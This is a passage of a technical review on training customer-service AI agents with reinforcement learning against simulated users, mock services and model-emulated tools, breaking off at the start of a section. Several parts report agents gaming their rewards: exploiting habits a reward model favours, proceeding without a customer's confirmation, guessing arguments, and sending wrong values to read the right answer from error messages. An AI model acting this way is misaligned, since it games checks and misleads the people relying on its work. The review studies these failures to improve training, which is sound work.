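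Calibrating a grader on human ratings is the most direct way to correct for differences in taste, but subtracting the average amount by which a model overrates conversations would change nothing in GRPO. Developers need people's comparisons of several attempts at the same task, so that they can choose or train a grader that ranks the attempts correctly. Ranking them correctly is hard. When Bernard and Balog compared simulated users with people's satisfaction across nine recommender systems, a language-model simulator was more reliable than an older agenda-based one, but it still had trouble reproducing the ranking of a varied set of systems. Attempts by one agent at one task usually differ much less than nine separate systems do.

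A calibrated grader can also become outdated as the agent changes. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs, each contrasting a reply that showed the exploited habits with one that didn't. Its accuracy on the original kind of test hardly changed (78.6% compared with 78.5%), and the agent then exploited it in mostly different ways. A program assembled the new pairs, so fresh judgements from psychologists might have worked better.

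The paper's remedy adds penalties during training and leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a larger language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller model then checks every reply for the habits listed so far, and each one it finds lowers the score by 0.5. In the single-reply experiment, the penalties raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80, and the score also held up when the agent talked to the simulated patient. The method can only catch a habit that has already appeared in the agent's replies, and it needs an extra model call for each reply or conversation it checks. It would also miss the false cancellation unless the models that write and apply the penalties could see the tool calls.

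## Do difficult or adapting simulated users train better agents?

Difficult customers should give an agent practice at drawing out missing details and handling objections, which cooperative ones may not provide. But this helps only if the agent can overcome the difficulty. If a customer is so awkward that the agent succeeds 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66) contain no success. All eight scores are then identical, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical scores. The source of the difficulty also matters. An agent can learn to deal with an irrelevant question, but it may have no good response if the customer never provides a necessary fact.

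### Four kinds of awkward customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, took four behaviours from marketing research and records of people using chatbots, and built a simulated customer for each:

- One asks for things the agent's tools can't do, such as a window seat when the train-booking function has no seat option.
- One wanders off topic, and complains if the agent ignores the small talk.
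- One loses patience when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. The chance of an outburst rises each time, and after the first the customer stays cynical.
- One sends very short or unfinished messages, such as "Book train, 2" or "I want to res".

All four still deliver the information the task requires. The software splits the customer's goal into pieces and tracks which ones the customer has conveyed. If a message breaks off, the lost part counts as unsent and the customer has to supply it later. Another check keeps the customer from leaving while the agent still needs a confirmation. GPT-4o-mini then reviews each conversation, and the software reruns any in which the customer left out part of the goal.

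Shim and colleagues tested five models on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about restaurants, hotels and travel. Off-topic talk lowered success the most, by an average of 29% relative to the same model's rate with a cooperative customer. The effect varied a lot between models. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 45.5% to 39.5% with the off-topic customer but only to 45.1% with the impatient one. All the models apologised more to the impatient customer, which used up steps in episodes limited to 30. The limit may therefore have caused some of the losses, although the researchers found that 30 steps were normally enough.

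Describing these behaviours in a prompt made less difference than building them from separate modules. When the MultiWOZ customer both wandered off topic and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 87.6% of the time with the prompted version and 76.1% with the modular one.

The researchers then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and simulated customers. They trained one version only on conversations with cooperative customers and another on conversations with customers who showed the four difficult behaviours, in equal shares.

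| Customer in the test | Trained on cooperative customers | Trained on difficult customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Off topic | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

The agent improved most when customers asked for unavailable services, where it is easy to demonstrate the right response, which is to decline that request and carry on with the rest. It also did no worse with cooperative customers. But the test used the same four behaviours as the training, so it doesn't show whether the agent could cope with kinds of difficulty it hadn't been trained on.

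*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its method, Persona Policies, adds instructions about the customer's manner to the prompt without changing the task. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program that generates these instructions. The search favours programs whose customers resemble real people and cover more of the range of human behaviour. For the service tasks, the comparison is with the 495 conversations from the 451-person study. The search started with broad traits such as terseness and scepticism and arrived at more practical instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message or answering only one question at a time. A search that started from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers did about as well, so the difficult behaviour seems to come from the human data rather than the researchers' starting point.

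The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations, either with ordinary simulated customers alone or with Persona Policies customers mixed in, with the same amount of data and number of training steps. They then tested the agents with sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers from another research group's simulator. The mixture raised success by a relative 17% on retail tasks and 8% on airline and retail tasks together, and a trial with people showed a difference in the same direction. Phan and colleagues also report that agents trained with MIMESIS-9B did better with nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5, but MIMESIS-9B and GPT-5.5 differ in much more than difficulty.

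In both fine-tuning experiments, the agent learned by imitating successful conversations, so every difficult customer in its training data came with an example of how to serve that customer. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to find a successful response itself.

### Customers whose sentences go missing

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested that harder case and found no reliable benefit. They left the simulated customer unchanged but removed parts of its replies before the agent read them. Software splits each reply into sentences and replaces each one, with probability p, with a marker reading "inaudible". The opening message always gets through, and the customer doesn't know when anything later goes missing. If the customer wants to return a water bottle, for instance, the agent may read how to pay the refund but not the order number.

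Masking changes how much the agent hears but not the customer's knowledge, mood or goals. Prompting the customer to be vague might change those too. The results of using a smaller model as the customer would be even harder to interpret. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained one agent with a customer played by a 20-billion-parameter model and another with a customer played by a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the data, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, but after eight passes this was no longer true.

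The main experiment trained Qwen3.5 models with two and four billion parameters using GRPO. The tasks came from τ²-bench's retail domain and from ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks based on MultiWOZ. The table shows the larger model's success with full replies and with masking at p = 0.4.

| Customer in training | τ²-bench, full | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, full | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
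| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Masked, p = 0.2 | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Masked, p = 0.4 | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rising from 0 to 0.4 | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Every agent did worse when some of the customer's sentences were masked. On τ²-bench, the two agents trained at a fixed masking rate lost fewer points than the one trained on full replies, but only because they did worse with full replies to begin with. The agent trained on the mixture seems slightly better than the one trained on full replies in both masked conditions, by 1.9 and 3.2 points. These gaps could be noise, because three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points and the researchers ran most configurations only once.

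The smaller model's results are also mixed. On τ²-bench, training at p = 0.4 raised its success rate with masked customers from 33.3% to 38.9%, while on ToolWOZ it lowered the rate from 63.7% to 62.1%. Its largest gain, 5.7 points, came from training and testing on ToolWOZ at p = 0.2, but even that was within the spread between runs. The experiment is good evidence against a large, dependable benefit from masked customers, but it could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points.

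Bao and colleagues found that asking more questions did little to raise success on ToolWOZ. They told the agent that replies might be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat them. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply, but success rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained on full replies.

To see why, they took 150 conversations at points where a needed detail appeared to be missing and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the masked reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, asking after every masked reply recovered 12%, and telling the agent which booking fields were missing recovered 14%. An audit later found that 45 of the 150 cases had wrong labels. In the other 105, a single request recovered 25% of the gain. A well-timed question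 therefore helps, though much less than restoring the reply, and asking after every masked reply loses most of that benefit.

The agents also had trouble recognising which booking details were missing. When asked to list them, the four-billion-parameter agents named 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those the customer had already given. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 75% and 2%. These numbers are only suggestive because they rely on the labels that later needed correction.

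One result does support the worry about easy customers. When masking removed the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained four-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time. After training on full replies, with an end-state check that did not reward waiting for confirmation, it went ahead without the "yes" 78% of the time.

### Comparing turns that reach the same point

Bao and colleagues think the problem is partly how GRPO assigns credit, because it gives a useful question and a pointless repeated search the same advantage if they occur in the same attempt. Extra reward for recovering lost information hadn't helped, because it rarely changed how attempts at a task compared with each other. Their alternative, STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimization), compares individual turns as well as whole attempts.

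Before each action, the agent writes a note that the customer can't see. It records what the task needs, what is still missing and what the agent has tried. A program reduces the note to a short key, which for bookings contains the type of booking, the pending action, the kinds of detail already known and the outcome of the last tool call. Turns with the same key count as the same situation if they come from at least three of the eight attempts at a task. Each of these turns then receives

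G_t = γ^(T−t) R

A_t = A_episode + clip((G_t − mean G) / σ, ±3)

where R is the attempt's final reward, T its last turn and γ = 0.95. A_episode is the ordinary GRPO advantage, the mean covers turns with the same key, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards across all eight attempts.

The paper's worked example can be applied to the cancelled flight. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so that σ is 0.5 and the ordinary advantages are +1 and −1. In three attempts, the agent reaches a point where it knows the customer is ill but not which trip to cancel. In two of these it asks, and finishes successfully three and five turns later, so G is 0.86 and 0.77. In the third it cancels a trip at random and fails, so G is 0. The mean G is 0.54, and the advantages of the three turns become +1.63, +1.46 and −2.09. The penalty for guessing is now about twice as large as under GRPO. The agent's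 notes don't have to be accurate, as long as it writes them the same way in the same situation.

STAGPO needs a brief round of fine-tuning first, on 33 of the model's own successful conversations. The fairest comparison therefore gives GRPO the same start. These are the success rates on ToolWOZ with masked customers (p = 0.4):

| Model and method | Trained on full replies | Trained on masked replies |
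|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, GRPO | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| 2 billion parameters, STAGPO | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, GRPO | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, STAGPO | 80.8% | 81.5% |

Training on masked replies hurt both models with GRPO but helped them with STAGPO, by 3.9 and 0.7 points. The direction of these effects supports the researchers' explanation, but both gains are smaller than the 6.1-point spread between identical runs, and the larger model's results come from single runs.

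Whether the model is fine-tuned first matters almost as much as the method. Without fine-tuning, the smaller model trained on masked replies reached 72.0% with GRPO and 67.1% with STAGPO, so the paper's headline gain of 4.8 points compares each method from its better starting point. Grouping the turns is still essential, because GRPO with the notes but no grouping reached only 60.1%. On τ²-bench, STAGPO's lead over GRPO for the smaller model shrinks from 16.6 points to 1.0 when both start from the fine-tuned model. All the tests used simulated customers and a visible marker for each lost sentence. Real people leave no marker when they forget to mention something, so the gap should be harder to notice.

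### A customer that wins when the agent fails

A fixed set of difficulties may stop being difficult once the agent has learned to handle it. An adversarial customer keeps looking for new weaknesses. The simplest way to train one is to reward it for the agent's failures:

r_customer = 1 − r_agent

This doesn't work, because the easiest way to make the agent fail is to make the task impossible. The customer with the cancelled flight can refuse to say which trip it means, or never confirm the cancellation. All eight attempts then score 0, and the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. It is worse if one attempt succeeds by guessing the reservation, because that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the agent learns to guess.

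(Some researchers use "adversarial" for a different contest. In *DIAL* (2025), the simulator's opponent is a detector that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones, so the simulator gains by being realistic.)

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, set limits on what the customer may do. In their system, StressSim, a conversation is valid only if the customer:

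- states or agrees to every fact the task requires before the agent supplies it;
- keeps pursuing the assigned goal;
- doesn't contradict itself;
- lets the conversation progress instead of obstructing it;
- doesn't repeat itself excessively;
- sounds like a plausible person.

A language model judges all six. The customer's score is

R_adv = −(share of sub-tasks completed) − β × (1 − C)

where C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 otherwise, and β = 5. A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, while an invalid one scores −5 or less, so the customer can't gain by making the task impossible unless the judge misses it. On 100 conversations, the judge's overall verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators. It agreed less well about whether the customer had supplied every fact, mostly because it was too strict.

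For each task, StressSim uses up to 20 trial conversations to search for harder customer behavior. It rewrites the instructions for planning the customer's moves but doesn't train the model that plays the customer. With the rewritten instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 on τ-bench retail, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task, fell from 32.0% to 10.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 29.6% to 11.2%. Common tactics included holding back a detail until a certain stage and changing or withholding consent just before the agent acted. The lower scores reflect the worst cases the search found for each task, so they don't measure how often real customers would cause such failures.

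Tactics developed against one agent often failed against another. Those developed against GPT-5.4 nano lowered Gemini's pass^4 to 18.4%, but neither they nor those developed against Gemini measurably affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Sharma and colleagues used StressSim to test agents, not to train them. During training, tactics might likewise stop working as the agent changes, and searching for new ones for 100 tasks would take up to 2,000 conversations.

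*RL-ADA* (2026) trained a customer agent and a service agent in turn and had them meet in five matches. The service agent's win rate dropped in the third and fifth matches, each time after the customer had trained. On separate test scenarios, the service agent stopped choosing the wrong tool, such as handing a dispute to a human when it should have dealt with the dispute itself. But its overall failure rate stayed at 33%, because it now failed on procedure and conversation quality. The experiment was small, and win rates varied by about eight points per match, but it shows why developers also need a fixed test. A win rate against a changing opponent can't show whether the agent has improved.

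### Customers that change during training

Rewarding both the simulated user and the agent for success avoids giving the user an incentive to obstruct, but Suh and colleagues warn that partners who train together can settle on private conventions that fail with people. For example, a simulated customer and an agent might come to use an odd phrase to mean "cancel the second trip".

Yu and colleagues train the agent with a population of learning customers, which makes it harder for the agent to rely on a convention it shares with just one of them. This helped more than varying the replies of a customer that doesn't learn, which is the best evidence so far for training the customer too. They tested the methods on persuasion, customer service and cooperative tasks, and report a similar gain with real users. The population is meant to add variety, though, rather than difficulty. Variety also helped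 in Zeng and colleagues' temperature experiment, where the customer became less predictable without being instructed to be difficult.

The customer can also change without learning anything itself. In *EAU*, by Cai and colleagues, the supervising coding agent can revise the environment, the rewards and the training settings as well as the simulated user. The user is a mixture:

- with probability ε, fixed rules choose the replies;
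- with probability 1 − ε, a language model writes them.

The rules make it easy to control what the simulated user reveals, and the language model provides more natural variation. The supervisor may make a task harder only once the agent's recent success rate has reached 80%. In the ColBench programming runs, this requirement blocked four proposed changes to conversation length. When the supervisor later cut the limit on conversation length from ten turns to six, the agent's average test score fell by 24.6 points, and restoring the limit recovered 17.7 of those points.

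On ColBench, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the complete system solved 60.0% of tasks, compared with 20.0% after PPO alone and 43.9% with InfoPO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. GPT-4o-mini played the user in these tests, whereas training began with a different model, so familiarity with one simulator is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain over PPO was smaller on τ²-bench, where average success rose from 18.5% to 21.5%, and InfoPO did better on the retail tasks (24.4% compared with 18.1%).

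As far as the experiments show, changes to the user explain little of the ColBench result. In the one test that changed only the user, the even mixture of rules and language model beat the language model alone by just 1.3 points. A supervisor without the rule-based user or the instructions for intervening during a run reached 20.7%, but the researchers removed both together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *EAU* could also use up to five training runs, including restarts, and the researchers didn't match total compute across methods. The intervention log records no lasting gain from any adjustment to the user. The mixing probability stayed at 0.5 throughout both ColBench runs that Cai and colleagues analysed, so those runs provide no evidence that adapting it during training helps.

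## What do hand-written mock services leave out?

Developers of mock services usually write the searches, changes and success messages that the tasks need. Reproducing a real service's refusals, delays and mix-ups takes extra work, and many mocks lack them. Published code shows what particular mocks leave out. There is much less evidence of how these omissions affect what agents learn, and it comes mostly from small models.

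### Two versions of one call

The simplest mock of a cancellation always succeeds:

```
cancel_booking(booking_id):
    bookings[booking_id].status = "cancelled"
    return "success"
```

A stricter version applies the economy-ticket rules from the flight example:

```
cancel_booking(booking_id, reason, request_id):
    if request_id in finished:                  # repeated request
        return finished[request_id]
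    b = bookings.get(booking_id)
    if b is missing or b.owner != verified_customer:
        return "booking not found"              # identity
    if b.status == "cancelled" or b.any_leg_flown:
        return "cannot cancel"
    if not (b.flight_cancelled_by_airline
            or now - b.booked_at <= 24 hours    # time limit
            or (b.insured and reason in covered_reasons)):
        return "cannot cancel"                  # fare rules
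    b.status = "cancelled"
    finished[request_id] = "cancelled, refund pending"
    occasionally: time out here                 # change made, reply lost
    return finished[request_id]
```

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to cancel the insured customer's flight. (The numbers are invented.) In the first four, it verifies the customer and asks for the reason before calling the function. In the other four, it calls the function immediately. One of the first four attempts fails because the conversation runs out of turns.

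| Mock | Careful attempts that succeed | Their average advantage | Hasty attempts that succeed | Their average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3 of 4 | −0.38 | 4 of 4 | +0.38 |
| Strict | 3 of 4 | +0.77 | 0 of 4 | −0.77 |

With the permissive mock, GRPO discourages verification because it takes extra turns and earns nothing, whereas the strict mock leads GRPO to encourage it. The strict mock's row holds only if the hasty attempts give up after the first refusal. An agent that reads "booking not found", verifies the customer and tries again would succeed. Training would then reinforce that recovery, which can't happen with the permissive mock because it never refuses the request.

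### What real services do that mocks often don't

| Flaw in the mock | Real behaviour it removes | Habit it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing validation | The service rejects a malformed date or phone number | Guessing at arguments |
| Missing permissions | The service refuses to change another customer's booking | Acting on any ID that appears in the conversation |
| No rate limits or timeouts | The service blocks a client that calls too often, and sometimes doesn't answer | Searching by brute force, with no practice at waiting |
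| No partial failures or delayed updates | One of two flights is cancelled, or a refund stays pending for days | Announcing success as soon as a call returns |
| No concurrent changes | Someone else buys the last seat between the search and the booking | Relying on a result from ten turns earlier |
| Tidy data | A search returns duplicate customers, empty fields and old formats | Taking the first match |
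| Error messages that give away the answer | The service returns a bare refusal or "error 500" | Sending a wrong value to learn the right one |

The habits in the last column are mostly inferences from how reinforcement learning works. Whether an agent forms them also depends on the reward. For example, an end-state check can penalise guessing a phone number if the wrong number ends up in the database, but it can't penalise relying on an old search result if nothing in the mock changes.

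Timeouts and server errors are fairly easy to add. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects seven kinds of fault into agents' tool calls. Timeouts make up 30% of them, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and failed connections 15%, and the rest are incomplete, malformed or empty replies. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also specifies whether a retry can succeed. It can after a temporary rate limit, but not after the service has suspended the account. An agent that meets only temporary faults in training can learn that retrying always works.

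Lost replies are harder to handle because the service has made the change but the agent has received no confirmation. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed 96 recorded model responses against a small test service while crashing the software that ran the agent or delivering requests twice. Across 200 such cases, three set-ups without protection against repeats each duplicated the change 117 times. A fourth set-up, which recorded every action and used a service that recognised repeated requests, produced no duplicates.

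When Xu switched off the step in which the software asks the service about unfinished actions, there were again no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the change, the software couldn't tell whether the change had gone through. Because the model responses were fixed in advance, the study tests the surrounding software, not whether an agent would check before retrying. An agent can't practise that check on a mock whose calls always return. Adjusting the reward doesn't help with this kind of flaw. Cai and colleagues point out that if a tool silently fails, changing the reward can't restore the interaction the agent should have had.

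### Mocks that models write

Writing mocks by hand is slow, so several groups have language models write them. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 environments with about 19 tools each. One model infers a plausible service from an existing task, plans its data and rules, and writes the code. A second model then makes 100 test calls, some deliberately invalid. A third reads the source code, the result and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved as expected. The team discards environments that score below 0.85. Each environment costs about $1, three quarters of which is spent on testing.

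The paper prints the code of one environment, a messaging app, which contains several of the flaws in the table. The app's rules require a phone number to be valid before anyone can send a message to it. But the validation function returns an invalid number as a successful check with the result "valid: false", and the sending function looks only at whether the check ran, so a message to "12ab" goes out. The agent can delete anyone's message with just its ID, although the function for deleting whole conversations does check permission. Another tool lets the agent set a message's status to "delivered", which in a real service depends on the network, so an agent that had to make sure a message arrived could mark it as delivered without checking.

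These flaws are in one published example, so they don't show how common such errors are across the 191 environments. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their mocks have no network delays, connection problems or realistic error patterns. The data-generation instructions also specify valid cross-references and consistent formats, so the records are tidier than those of most companies.

Working on a larger scale, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 descriptions of software functions for *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*. They grouped the functions into over 1,000 domains by comparing their parameters, generated a database structure for each domain, and turned the functions into Python code that reads or writes that database. A description of parameters seldom explains when a service will refuse a request, so this method probably misses many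 refusals. In the domains that τ-bench covers, the researchers found their code very similar to the benchmark's own, but τ-bench's services are also mocks, so the similarity doesn't show that the code behaves like a real service.

They used the mocks to produce example conversations for fine-tuning. They kept a conversation only if its final database matched the expected one or, when the task didn't change the database, if the agent made exactly the expected calls. Conversations in which a tool returned an error could stay, because the agent may have recovered. Teaching recovery this way takes little extra work, provided that the mock returns errors.

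Agents can still learn useful skills from imperfect mocks. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Song and colleagues' environments, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 38.2% to 44.8% on τ-bench and from 28.9% to 41.9% on a set of multi-turn tool tasks. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, training on the half of the environments most similar to the test worked about as well as training on the least similar half, so the model seems to have learned something general about using tools. But τ-bench and the multi-turn tasks also use mocks, so neither can show whether the model picked up habits that would cause problems with a real service.

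Generated environments also vary in how thoroughly anyone checks them. *Agent-World* (2026) requires that a tool's code compile and that the environment contain at least one valid tool and one valid test case. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld, a test suite with imitations of nine everyday apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, has 1,780 tests that cover 98% of its own code. These tests are good evidence that the imitations work as their developers intended, but they don't check whether the real apps work the same way.

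*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) includes tools that depend on each other in ways their descriptions don't reveal. Most mocks lack such dependencies. Its 34 tools imitate a phone assistant's, and they call real web services where the researchers couldn't write a local version. If cellular service is off, sending a message fails with a connection error, and the agent has to work out that it should turn the service on. In some scenarios, low battery mode prevents this, so the agent must first turn that mode off. Other scenarios withhold a tool that the task requires, and the agent should respond that the task can't be done.

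The scoring checks for "milestones", which are events that must happen, such as the correct text appearing in the message database, and "minefields", which are events that must not. In one scenario the agent cannot find out the current time, so any call to the function that computes time differences must use an invented value. GPT-4 made the call anyway, so it scored 0 for the whole conversation.

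### Where the service rules live

Developers can put a rule such as "no refund without insurance" in the agent's instructions, in the tool's code or in the database. Where they put the rule determines what happens when the agent breaks it.

- If the rule is only in the instructions, the call succeeds and the agent learns of its mistake only through the reward. τ-bench treats its cancellation rules this way.
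- If the rule is in the tool's code, the call returns an error. But every tool that can make the same change needs the same check. If cancel_booking checks the insurance and a general update_booking function doesn't, the agent can set the status to "cancelled" through the second one.
- If the rule is in the database, it applies to every write, whichever tool makes it.

Zeng and colleagues chose the database for LOGIGEN, the system behind the temperature experiment. A language model writes a set of business rules and turns them into tables and triggers, small programs that a database runs automatically when data changes. A trigger that runs before a change can reject it, and one that runs afterwards can make further changes, such as opening an approval request for an expensive flight. A second model checks each stage against the one before it and has errors corrected. LOGIGEN produced over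 2,000 environments this way.

Triggers have little effect on training if the tasks never come near a rule. Zeng and colleagues therefore start each task close to a boundary. If a rule allows at most N of something, the database begins with N − 1. In the paper's example, a business-travel portal allows three flights per trip, so the traveller would start with two and the agent could add only one more. For rules without a number, the starting state is one valid step away from a violation.

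The reward also takes account of violations. Let D_t be the number of database rows that differ from the target after turn t, and D_0 the number at the start. Progress is

P_t = 1 − min(D_t, D_0) / D_0

and each turn receives P_t − P_{t−1} if the call succeeds, or a fixed penalty −λ if it breaks a rule. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) During training, only negative values are added to the turn's ordinary GRPO advantage. A rule violation therefore counts against the agent even in an attempt that eventually succeeds.

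The travel portal shows that compiled rules can have gaps too. To cancel a flight, the agent must calculate the refund, which is the full price soon after booking and half of it later. If the amount is wrong, the error message gives the right one, so an agent can enter zero, read the answer and try again, incurring only one penalty. An agent could apparently also exceed the limit of three flights by adding a fourth while the others are still pending, because the triggers in the printed code update the number of flights only when a booking's status changes. Verifying the traveller's identity and asking for confirmation remain in the instructions because they happen in the conversation, which the database doesn't record.

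LOGIGEN's agents did well on τ²-bench, but the experiments compare training stages and algorithms. They don't compare environments with and without triggers, so we don't know how much the triggers or the starting states contributed.

### Training on disturbed episodes

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what tidy training leaves out. It disturbs 199 single-turn tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure, usually a bug report from a widely used agent framework. It tests 21 models, nearly all with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

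| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typos in the request, or a reworded tool description | Under 5 points |
| Available actions | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Reward-relevant details | A name or description that makes the wrong tool look cheaper or faster | About 40 points |
| Transitions | The first call returns a timeout, a rate limit or another error | About 30 points |

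"Reward-relevant" refers to information that should guide the choice of tool. The score itself doesn't change. Larger models were more accurate on undisturbed tasks but didn't reliably lose less accuracy when tasks were disturbed. These models are well behind the current best, but *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026) found a similar pattern. When faults were introduced, the larger of two gpt-oss models kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The software around the model may matter more than the model's size, but the evidence is only suggestive.

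Zhou, Yuan and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on disturbed examples, a method they call ToolRL-DR. The training covered the first three kinds of disturbance but no runtime errors. Subtracting the reported losses from each model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks gives these results:

| Training | Undisturbed | Misleading details | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
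| No additional training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Imitating undisturbed examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, undisturbed | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on disturbed examples recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to misleading details and about a quarter of that lost to runtime errors. The researchers emphasise the second result because the agent had never seen such an error in training. But the first row suggests that roughly half of that second gain only restores what the untrained model could do, since ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have made the model slightly worse at recovering from errors. The second row shows that after imitating examples in which nothing went wrong, the model almost never recovered from an error. Its accuracy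 on undisturbed tasks hardly changed, so a developer who tested it only on a reliable mock would not have noticed the problem.

The agent also became more persistent, but it didn't clearly get better at judging when to retry. Across 1,194 tests with runtime errors, it gave up in about 240, down from 380, and retried with a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. The benchmark can't show whether retrying was appropriate, because it always gives full credit for a retry with the correct call, even after an error that means the agent lacks authorisation. A real service would usually refuse again after such an error, and retrying after a timeout might book a second flight. Because the benchmark is itself a permissive mock in this respect, an agent trained directly on its runtime errors could learn to treat every refusal as temporary.

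### When a mock is too strict

All this gives developers a reason to put every rule into code, but doing so can stop an agent from learning the rules. Suppose a customer without insurance asks to cancel an economy ticket five days after booking. The agent should decline, so the database should end up unchanged.

| What the agent does | Score with the permissive mock | Score with the strict mock |
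|---|---|---|
| Reads the rules and declines | 1 | 1 |
| Calls cancel_booking without checking | 0 | 1, because the call fails |

With the permissive mock, an agent that breaks the rule in half its attempts gets advantages of +1 and −1 and learns to decline. With the strict mock, every attempt scores 1, so the advantages are all zero and GRPO gets no training signal. If trying the call takes less effort than reading the rules, other tasks may teach the agent to rely on the service to reject calls that break them. This fails when a real service doesn't enforce the rule. For example, many companies rely on their staff to know who qualifies for a refund, and their software will issue one to anyone.

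A permissive mock is therefore harmful mainly when the reward is permissive too, as when the reference solution itself includes the forbidden cancellation.

Scoring the attempt as well as the outcome avoids much of this problem. Zeng and colleagues penalize any call that breaks a rule, and a ToolSandbox-style minefield could set the score to 0 if the agent tries to cancel the uninsured ticket. But either method would also penalize an agent for using a service as its designers intended. Some booking systems are designed for clients to submit a request and find out whether it qualifies, and a refusal does no harm.

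The safest default is for the mock to enforce the same rules as the real service, and for the instructions and the reward to cover the rest. Developers have to compare the two services to do this. If they can't, or if the agent will work for several companies, they could turn enforcement on in some episodes and off in others while scoring violations the same way in both. The agent then couldn't count on the service to refuse a forbidden action. Varying enforcement this way hasn't been tested in any of the systems described here.

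## What happens when a language model plays the tool?

A mock service needs a database and code for every function, but a model-emulated tool needs only a language model to write the responses. One model can therefore imitate thousands of services, including ones whose code the developer has never seen. Several groups have raised agents' benchmark scores by training them this way. There is much less evidence that the responses are accurate. In the most direct test, models usually got the stored data wrong after a call that changed it.

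### One emulated call

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its system, Simia. An airline agent calls get_user_details for the user nina_cho_7712, who is not in any database. The model emulating the tool receives descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far, the required response format and one example conversation.

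The model first looks for the answer in the example conversation, but finds no such call there. It then takes what it can from a reservation mentioned earlier and fills the other fields with plausible data. The finished record for Nina Cho lists an email address, a home address at 123 Main St in New York, a birth date in March 1990, a credit card, regular membership and one reservation, T702LM.

The agent can't tell this record from a real one. That may not matter if the agent only has to learn to read customer records. But if the airline's rules depend on membership level, the invented word "regular" determines what the customer is entitled to.

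### Plausible responses and correct ones

Code computes each response from stored data. An emulator like the one above has only the text in its prompt, which leads to four kinds of error. In the flight example, they could look like this:

- **No stored state.** After the agent cancels the trip, the only trace is a success message in the conversation. A later lookup shows the trip as cancelled only if the model takes that message into account.
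- **Invented records.** The agent guesses a reservation number. A database would return an error, but the emulator may write a reservation to match.
- **Contradictions.** The ticket has insurance in the first lookup and none in the second.
- **Leniency.** The agent leaves out a required argument, and the call succeeds because the model works out what the agent meant.

The last problem is easy to measure. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent malformed calls to ten open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Some calls lacked a required argument, and others had an argument of the wrong type or one that the tool doesn't accept. The models failed to identify the error in 9% to 23% of cases. Ordinary validation code would catch most of these errors.

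Contradictions also undermine GRPO, because the facts may differ between attempts at the same task. In eight attempts to cancel the flight, the emulator may return an insured ticket in five and an uninsured one in three. GRPO then compares correct refusals in those three with attempts at what is now a different task. Putting the ticket's details in the emulator's prompt reduces this problem. Li and colleagues partly do this by telling the emulator to reuse any relevant result from the example conversation.

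### How often models get the data right

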